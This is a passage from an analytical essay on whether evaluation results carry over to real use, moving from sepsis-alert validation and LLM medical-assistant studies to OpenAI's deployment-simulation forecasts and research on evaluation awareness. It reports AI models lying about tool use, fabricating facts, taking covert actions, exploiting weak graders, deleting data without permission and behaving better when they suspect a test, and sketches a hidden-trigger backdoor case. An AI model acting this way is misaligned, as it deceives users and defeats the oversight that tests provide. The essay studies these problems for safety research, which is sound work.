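The same reasoning works for a simpler quantity, the share of sepsis cases in which an alert fires. The following numbers are invented. At hospital A, staff have already ordered antibiotics for 80% of sepsis patients by the time the alert could help. The alert fires for 90% of these patients and for 20% of the others, so it catches 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76% of cases. Hospital B wants to know what to expect. Suppose the only marker is on staff orders, because B's doctors order antibiotics later. If $c$ records whether an order came first, then

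$$P^*(\text{alert} \mid \text{sepsis}) = \sum_c P(\text{alert} \mid c, \text{sepsis})\,P^*(c \mid \text{sepsis})$$

B has to re-measure only how often orders come first, which it can do from old records without running the model. If orders come first in 30% of B's cases, the alert will catch 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 20 = 41% of them overall. The 76% was also a poor measure of the alert's usefulness at A, since the alert caught only 20% of the patients nobody had started treating.

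A marker elsewhere would require more work. If B's laboratory results reach the record later than A's, the alert may respond differently, so B has to run the model on its own patients. If B defines sepsis differently, it has to decide which of its past patients count as cases and then measure both factors again.

### Who justifies the diagram?

One objection is that the formula is reliable only if the diagram is correct, and the data from hospital A cannot show where the markers belong. Leaving a variable out of the diagram is also an assumption.

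Suppose that half of the sepsis cases at each hospital are severe, and that the alert fires for 50% of untreated severe cases but only 10% of untreated mild ones. Doctors at A treat the sickest patients first, so only a quarter of A's untreated patients are severe, which gives the 20% above. At B, the timing of orders doesn't depend on severity, so half of the untreated patients are severe and the alert fires for 30% of them overall. If the alert still fires for 90% of treated patients, it catches 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 30 = 48% of B's cases, not the 41% given by the formula. The formula was wrong because the diagram omitted severity as a common cause of orders and alerts, although the marker was in the right place.

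Pearl and Bareinboim accept that such assumptions have to come from scientific knowledge. They complain that research on external validity mostly lists "threats", or things that might go wrong, and seldom states the conditions under which a result would carry over. Researchers look careful when they cite threats, but "the more explicit the assumption, the more criticism it invites." Pearl and Bareinboim think this criticism is worth having. In the invented case, any doctor who looked at the diagram could have pointed out that sicker patients get antibiotics sooner. Hospital B could then have added severity to the diagram, counted its patients by both severity and treatment, and got 48%.

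This is a good reply to someone who prefers to leave the assumptions unstated, because they are needed either way, but it does not show that any particular diagram is correct. Some diagrams have testable consequences. The first diagram, for example, implies that the alert fires equally often for untreated sepsis patients at every hospital. A developer with data from three hospitals could check whether this holds among them, though a fourth might still be different.

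### Later versions and local validation

Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. Hospitals can adjust this version to their own past records before using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had made this adjustment. It did better than the first version everywhere, and its AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had acted. But the results varied widely between the sites:

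| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUROC | Threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | Correct alerts at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital that copied its threshold from another could miss far more cases or raise far more false alarms than it expected. The researchers suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during a hospital stay, which would explain why it did worst at the two sites that were each a single large academic center.

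The 60% figure excludes some sepsis cases. The model cannot make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour but had no blood count. At Michigan, they were 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

The poor result for the first version did not hold everywhere either, as its AUROC at these four systems ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. An earlier meta-analysis had found an average of 0.65, with almost all of the variation between sites due to real differences rather than chance. A hospital that read only the 2021 study would have had a better estimate than one that read only Epic's figures, but it still could not have known how well the model would perform on its own patients.

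The usual remedy is *local validation*, in which each hospital tests the model on its own patients before relying on it. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this and note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without it. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organizations still used the first.

Mass General Brigham's test is a good example to follow. Its staff trained the second version on about 250,000 of their own encounters from 2023. They then ran it on every adult patient from March to August 2024 without showing clinicians the scores, and compared the scores with patients' outcomes. Dutta and colleagues also checked performance week by week and found no sign of drift. A silent trial like this avoids the extrapolator's circle because the hospital measures its own patients directly. This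 is possible because the hospital's existing records are enough to identify the sepsis cases under a given definition.

Silent trials are limited because clinicians behave differently once they can see the alerts. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if someone has ordered both antibiotics and a culture. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which can then make the patient count as a case the model correctly predicted. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, because their data come from after the hospitals switched the model on. They found no significant change in sepsis rates, which is somewhat reassuring. Their study was not designed to show whether the alerts saved lives.

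A prediction must also come early enough to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read about eight real cases and would have started antibiotics, on average, seven hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition. With a gap that long, an alert two hours before the official onset would come five hours after clinicians would have started treatment, but local validation against the official onset would count it as a success.

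### People using language models for medical decisions

A silent trial measures a model's output, but not what people would do with it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this in a randomized experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios as if the problem were their own. They then chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

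The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 responses from each group.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

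In the transcripts of conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their scores when tested alone. One reason was that participants left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of these. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

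The second loss was larger. Participants often left a relevant condition out of their final answer even after a model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Predicting users' results from the models' scores therefore required assuming that people would describe their symptoms fully and would recognize the best suggestion. Both assumptions were false. Reweighting the scores could not have corrected for the first, because the models always received the full scenario and the test contained no partial descriptions. Testing the model alone provides no evidence about the second, because users judge the suggestions after the model has answered.

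### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also asked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these failures. They scored the models on 236 questions about the same conditions as the scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario in which fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

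Simulated patients seemed more promising, since they at least converse with the model. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and had it consult each of the three models, for 300 conversations in total.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
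| Real participants using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

For naming conditions, the simulation correctly showed that some of the models' knowledge would be lost in conversation, but it greatly understated how much. For choosing an action, it showed no loss. The simulation was also a poor guide to which scenarios would cause trouble, because the simulated patients' success in a given scenario was unrelated to real participants' success at naming conditions and only weakly related to their success at choosing an action. The simulated patients were also too consistent. For choosing an action, 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario produced either ten correct answers out of ten or none.

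These results come from conversations in August to October 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap. We cannot tell from the models' scores alone, because a model that already names a relevant condition 94.9% of the time can improve by only about five points. Any large gain for users would have to come from models asking better questions and making the right answer easier to recognize. The participants were also not ill. Real patients might describe their symptoms more carefully because they feel them, or less carefully because they are frightened, and we cannot tell which from an experiment with invented scenarios.

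Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did not succeed and fail in the same places as real people, and they recommend testing with a diverse group of real users before any public release. If the results had matched, a developer might have reused the simulation for similar models.

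## Forecasting misbehaviour from past conversations at OpenAI

A company that already runs a popular chatbot has records of what real users typed, which are a better source of test conversations than simulated users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used such records at OpenAI to forecast how often an unreleased model would misbehave, then checked the forecasts after release. It also scored a rival forecast that every rate would stay the same. This rival forecast, which applies the uniformity premise, was surprisingly hard to beat.

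### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues call their method *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
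4. The team settles on a list of categories, fixes a grading prompt for each, and records the share of replies that the grader flags. These shares are the forecasts.
5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the results with the forecasts.

Suppose a user sent GPT-5.2 three messages about a tax return. GPT-5.4 receives those messages and GPT-5.2's first two replies, and writes its own third reply. If the grader flags 20 out of 100,000 such replies for invented facts, the forecast for GPT-5.4 is 20 per 100,000.

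Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the share of flagged replies when model $X$ continues conversations that users had with model $Y$, and let $r(X)$ be the share after $X$ is released. The forecast uses $r(X \to Y)$ to estimate $r(X)$. This assumes that users will bring similar conversations to the new model and that the model replies in the simulation as it would in the product.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All the conversations come from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The team excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, outside software using OpenAI's API, and the coding tool Codex. The forecasts therefore cover only the remaining ChatGPT traffic,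 and they provide little evidence about how the model behaves when, for example, a company uses it to process files.

For GPT-5.4, the team tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as making up web search results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the final reply in each conversation. If this grader misses half of all cases both before and after release, a forecast can match the measured rate even though both are half the true rate.

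The team registered its forecasts and three hypotheses in March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. The hypotheses were that the simulation would beat the assumption of unchanged rates, that it would beat OpenAI's existing tests, and that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur more than about once in 35,000 replies. On April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, the team registered revised forecasts from an improved simulation. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

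### Direction and size

OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the harmful content categories. Across three model changes, the real rates in these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%).

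These are small numbers, and three of the existing test's six misses were in one category, extremism. The test found no extremist replies from any model, which the team scored as a wrong prediction each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 cases and the existing test in 7 out of 10. Only four of the 13 cases involve GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts. The simulation got all four right and the existing test got two. A forum post announcing the work, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, presents the 92% as a result of the GPT-5.4 study, but that figure combines all three changes.

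OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also reports how close the predicted rates were to the actual ones. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, such as a forecast of 15 or about 7 per 100,000 when the actual rate was 10.

Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than others (rates per 100,000 replies):

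| Category | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating that it is in an evaluation | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

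The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

### Assuming that nothing changes

Some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times as common as others, and these differences tend to persist from one model to the next, so a correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87, and the median error is again about 1.5. On these two measures, the simulation was barely better than assuming that the rates stay the same.

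The registered comparison used a logarithmic score. If $p$ is the predicted rate and $\hat\theta$ is the share of real replies that the grader flagged, the score for a category is

$$-\bigl[\hat\theta \ln p + (1-\hat\theta)\ln(1-p)\bigr]$$

Lower scores are better, and the true rate gets the lowest score on average. The simulation scored better than the unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. To test the difference, the team considered every way of swapping the two methods' scores within categories. The average was at least as favorable to the simulation as the observed one in 66% of these combinations (p = 0.66), so the result does not support the hypothesis that the simulation is better overall. The simulation did beat rates estimated from Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmatory because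 they had corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

The average depends heavily on a few common behaviors. The simulation's loss on fabricated facts counted about 21 times as much as its win on the model stating that it is in an evaluation, although the win was by a larger factor. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average. That category may also be unreliable, since OpenAI suspects in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that removing personal details from conversations causes false alarms there. Still, the category was on the registered list, and dropping it after seeing the result would defeat the purpose of registering.

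Williams and colleagues explain the result by grouping the categories by how much their actual rate changed. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed by less.

This split is less informative than it looks because it sorts the categories by what happened. Assuming no change is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and nearly right in the second. Before release, a forecaster can see whether the simulation predicts a change, but not which group a category belongs to. In the published figures, the simulated rate differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. The simulated rate was closer to the outcome than the old rate in four of them and further away in the other four. A large predicted change was therefore a reason to investigate,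 but not a reason to replace the old rate with the forecast.

The three losses in the first group were calculator hacking, emotional reliance, and mental health (reinforcing delusional or paranoid beliefs). In all three, the forecast was below GPT-5.2's rate, but the actual rate rose. These are the worst errors for a safety check because they make a growing problem look like a shrinking one.

The general premise worked well here because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had much in common. One developer released them about three months apart, for the same product and many of the same users, and nine of the 20 rates barely changed. On Norton's account, it is these facts that justify the inference. The old rates may be good enough for a company that only wants to know roughly how many harmful replies its moderators will have to handle.

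The old rates can't warn of a change, because using them as a forecast assumes there won't be one. Lying about tools more than tripled with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. The old rates also can't predict a behavior that has never occurred before. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their audit of a simulated deployment would have found it before release. This was a retrospective test on one fairly common behavior, so it is only limited evidence that the audit would find the next new behavior.

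OpenAI has so far used the forecasts mostly as warnings. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes them as a check for large increases that would prompt further investigation. The card estimated that 99.9534% of replies would not violate the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected a lower violation rate in the product because of additional safeguards. The study later measured 63, which is further from the revised forecast of 36.5 than from the original one. Changes to the measurements may account for some of the difference.

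### Different conversations or an unfaithful simulation?

A forecast can fail because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model works. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a further simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. The overall error then splits into two factors:

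$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor keeps the model and the simulation the same and varies only the conversations, so it measures the effect of a changed mix of conversations. The second uses conversations from the same deployment, so any difference between the rates must come from the simulation, apart from sampling noise. The factors can also cancel, so that if the old conversations double the rate and the simulation halves it, the forecast will be exactly right despite both errors.

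The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfectly faithful, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the simulation must account for a factor of at least eight. The team thinks the most likely cause is that it generated the replies with different software from the software that runs ChatGPT, a mismatch it has since fixed. Calculator hacking involves the web browser, so it is plausibly also especially sensitive to how the simulation handles tools.

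Reweighting could correct for a change in the mix of conversations, but not for an unfaithful simulation, which changes how likely misbehavior is in a given conversation.

The developer can partly check the second error before release by simulating the model already in use and comparing the result with that model's known rates. This avoids some of the extrapolator's circle. OpenAI published such a comparison alongside its forecasts for GPT-5.5, which showed that some estimates were significantly biased. The company called the method "still experimental."

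Correcting the GPT-5.4 forecast for the simulation's error on GPT-5.2 improves it for harassment but worsens it for help with non-violent crime. The correction assumes that the simulation distorts both models equally, which was evidently not true in both categories. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 produced harassment at a rate of 37.6 per 100,000, compared with 56.0 in reality. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by the same ratio gives about 54, much closer to the actual 63.4. For help with non-violent crime, the same correction lowers the forecast from 12.0 to about 8, further from the actual 11.4.

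OpenAI considers it good news that the simulation is the main problem, because a company can improve its software more easily than it can predict what users will do. This seems right for the errors in this study. But users' conversations changed little partly because the models were so similar. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would work for a model that offers users something very different. If a new model could manage people's bank accounts, users would make requests that no old conversation contains, and a more faithful simulation would not add them.

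Using more recent conversations may help forecasts account for gradual changes. For the typical category, misbehavior rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of this weekly variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions during those weeks. However, the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

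Coding agents are much harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, such as reading a file, running a program or sending a network request, and each result depends on the state of other systems. Nobody can fully restore those systems to their earlier state. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems is also dangerous, because it could delete data or leak secrets.

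Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate plausible tool results. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. A judge model saw the original run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator could look at the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results, and read-only versions of network services.

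OpenAI has since used the method on its current flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for severe misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without permission, compared with 73 of Sol's. This comparison depends less on the exact rates being accurate, because both models faced the same tasks and the same kind of simulated tools. OpenAI describes the result as evidence about internal use, since outside users bring different work.

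### Do models notice the simulation?

Models may behave better when they recognize a test, so a simulation should look like ordinary use. Williams and colleagues compared real GPT-5.2 conversations with simulated ones and with standard tests. They asked another copy of GPT-5.2 whether each conversation came from an evaluation, and they searched the model's reasoning for signs that it suspected an evaluation.

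| | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the model judges it an evaluation | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Model says that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Model reasons about how its work will be graded or monitored | 0.12% | within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate | 0.84–76% |

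The copy often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py." Replayed conversations rarely contain these clues because real users wrote the messages.

The results for Astra are less reassuring. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI notes that several models produced the original traffic, and it gives more weight to a test in which Sol had to pick the real run and chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. But that test measures what Sol can detect, while the 9.6% comes from Astra's reasoning. OpenAI also repeated the comparison of severe flags using only tasks where neither model mentioned an evaluation, and Astra still had about 57% fewer. Restricting the tasks this way helps if awareness always appears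 in the reasoning that the monitor reads, but it cannot exclude runs where Astra suspected a test without writing it down.

A reply to the forum post suggests that models become suspicious when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly. If so, mistakes by the tool simulator could make a model suspicious even in a conversation that a real user wrote.

### Rare events, longer conversations and outside researchers

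A simulation can find only behaviors that occur in its sample, so it can miss rare ones. OpenAI says that its experiments cannot be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including a case. The failure would then occur dozens of times in the hundreds of millions of conversations after release.

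Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more conversations that are likely to cause trouble, then reweighting the results to match ordinary use. But if a failure occurs only when people use a new feature, no sample of old conversations will reveal it, so developers still need tests designed to provoke rare failures.

The claim that no new misbehavior appeared in GPT-5.4's real traffic also covers only behaviors that occur in at least one in 35,000 conversations. The team assumed that its audit of about 700,000 conversations would find any new type of misbehavior with at least ten examples. A behavior that occurs once in 35,000 conversations would appear about 20 times on average, which leaves some margin for chance. But the study offers little evidence that the audit would always find a type with ten examples.

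Each simulation also stops after one reply. In real use, the user responds to that reply, and a slightly more flattering model might lead to a very different conversation over an hour. The old conversations cannot show this because they contain only what users said to the old model. Early experiments with several simulated turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates, but extra turns may still help for some categories. Encouraging emotional reliance, which the forecast underestimated by a factor of three, seems likely to be one of them, although the study does not test this.

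Outside researchers usually can't use the method in this form because they don't have the conversations. Williams and colleagues instead tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection contributed by volunteers in 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI data. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could therefore roughly check a developer's claims. But these conversations came from users of earlier OpenAI models, and nobody has shown that they work equally well for other companies' models.

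Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which the graders used to detect deception. Without that reasoning, the average error in the nine categories that depend on it rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant.

### Scoring the forecaster

Forecasts like these can also test whether a developer understands its model. Two years before OpenAI's study, Chan proposed this in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* for the research organization GovAI. In a *prediction evaluation*, a developer sees the results of one set of tests and predicts the results of another.

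Suppose a risky model needs a regulator's approval before release. The regulator takes the developer's test results and builds new tests of the same kind of task with more varied inputs. It describes the new tests to the developer, who must predict whether the model will succeed on each one, working in a monitored setting where it cannot run them. If the developer gets only about half of these yes-or-no predictions right, the regulator has reason to doubt its safety claims and could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring, or refuse approval for now.

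This tests a different skill from deployment simulation. OpenAI could run its new model on old conversations as often as it liked, and was trying to predict what would happen after release. Chan's developer has to predict how the model will behave on new cases from an understanding of the model, without running it on them. But the new cases are still tests, so a good score doesn't show that the developer can predict behaviour in deployment. A poor score is more informative, because someone who can't predict a slightly different test probably can't predict real use.

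Chan acknowledges that it might be simpler to run more tests and skip the predictions. If the model behaves safely across a wide range of tests, this may justify some confidence even when individual results were surprising. Prediction evaluations would also be of little use if everyone were equally bad at them. But more tests only help with conditions that someone thought to include, and a developer that was repeatedly surprised has reason to expect surprises in the conditions left out.

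The regulator also has to decide what counts as a good prediction. Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. For a new version of an existing product, another natural comparison is a prediction that misbehaviour rates will stay the same, which is a stricter test. OpenAI's simulation would have failed this stricter test for GPT-5.4 on the registered score.

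How a regulator scores errors affects what developers predict. Underestimating a danger is usually worse than overestimating it, but if the regulator penalizes only underestimates, developers can protect themselves by overestimating every danger. Chan suggests also judging the reasoning behind each prediction, or penalizing developers who consistently overestimate. A regulator could ask OpenAI why it forecast that calculator hacking would become rarer, and whether the simulated browser worked like the real one.

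## Tests that the tested system may recognise

The mismatch between OpenAI's simulation and ChatGPT was an accident that the company could fix by changing its software. A harder problem arises when a model behaves differently because it has noticed that it is being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is this recognition, whether or not the model expresses it. If it affects behavior, a test can contain exactly the tasks that users will bring and still wrongly predict how the model will behave in use.

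Evaluation awareness also changes which differences an evaluator can safely ignore. Unlike the dark corner pixel in Corfield's handwritten digits, a detail irrelevant to a task may still matter because it may reveal that the task is a test. An evaluator therefore has to match more than the features that make tasks easy or hard.

Reweighting can't correct the result either. If the evaluator's description of the inputs leaves out the revealing detail, the system behaves differently in the test and in use on what is recorded as the same input, so the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. If the description includes the detail, and the detail occurs only in real use, coverage fails.

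### What models do when they suspect a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, published results on *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against such behavior before acting (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI cautioned that the models might also have become better at recognizing tests, in which case the improvement in real use could be smaller.

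Some evidence supports this worry. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, Apollo, 2025) reports that models behaved covertly more often when researchers removed their awareness of the test, and less often when researchers added it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) concludes that a model can look safer partly because it recognizes the test.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model takes covert actions in 0.1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 1% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs but only 5% of runs in real use, the rate of covert actions will be 0.28% in testing and about 0.96% in use. An evaluator who could see the suspicion in each run could correct for this difference by reweighting the runs, but the suspicion doesn't always appear in the model's output.

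peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, changed only what the prompt said about the setting. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 worked in an environment designed to tempt it into a shortcut, and took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by announcing that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same announcement made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. An announcement is also different from a model working out for itself that it is in a test.

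Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10% of runs across peralice's wider set of such environments, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it exploited flawed scoring in a benchmark task that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, so its low average may be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary work.

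Models can look less safe in a test they recognise. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six OpenAI models respect warnings, and compared the results with similar cases from real use of Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

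The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to matter more than whether they noticed the test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that it measured respect for warnings, but in 22.8% when they inferred that it measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because they took the warnings for planted instructions. The test cases and real cases match only roughly, so other differences may explain part of the gap between test and real results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test kept some value for comparing models, although six models are a small sample. But an evaluator who assumed that test awareness always raises scores would have corrected all six results in the wrong direction.

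### How often models recognize tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to say whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The collection contains 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Here, AUROC is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

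These figures depend on choices that have little to do with awareness. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the replies in the "real" transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in scores and could change the ranking. All the judging models tended to find transcripts with Claude's replies more like real use. Questions that worked well on one model could also give near-chance results on another, which makes the second model look less aware than it is.

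Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly. What a model says unprompted gives a lower bound, which varies widely between tests. Hobbhahn reports a rate of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for later experimental models. But Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Apollo in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming.

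Rates of evaluation awareness also change quickly. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the rates in Chinese models had risen within months from almost zero to nearly the level in American models. According to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), a laboratory called Neo Research made the measurements, on models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A low rate for one version of a model is therefore weak evidence that the next version's rate will be low.

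### A test has to be safe

Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI agent would misuse access to its payment system. The test uses fake payments because nobody yet knows whether to trust the agent. Once deployed, the agent has to make at least some real payments to pay invoices. More generally, a test of an untrusted system must limit the harm the system can do more tightly than a useful deployment can. This difference remains however realistic the test is in other respects, and some safety researchers call it the *safe-to-dangerous shift*.

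A model may not be able to see the difference, since a fake payment system could respond exactly like a real one, so we can't conclude that every model will recognise every test. But evaluators can only hide this difference and can't remove it, so they need evidence that they have hidden it well enough. Evidence that a model usually fails to tell the two apart isn't enough, because the model could do serious harm by misbehaving only in the few cases where it can.

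Measuring evaluation awareness has the same problem. An evaluator has to observe a model in both tests and real use to find out how well it distinguishes them, but observing a new model in a dangerous deployment requires deploying it. The evaluator might build a pretend deployment and check whether the model behaves the same there as in the test. But the pretend deployment is also a test, and if the model recognized it as one, its consistent behavior would not show how it acts in real use. Transcripts from earlier models avoid the danger, but those models had different abilities and permissions.

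A developer can reduce the problem by releasing a model in stages. An agent might first make payments of up to ten dollars, then a hundred, then a thousand, with someone reviewing its behavior before each increase. Each stage provides evidence from real use about the next one. But the final stage still gives the agent powers it didn't have in any earlier stage.

### A trigger that is rare in tests and common in use

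Suppose a model behaves safely unless its input contains some trigger, and then always causes harm. The trigger might be a sign of real use, or simply a condition that the test's authors overlooked. Its frequency is one in a million in the test and one in a hundred in use:

| | Test | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Frequency of the trigger | 0.0001% | 1% |
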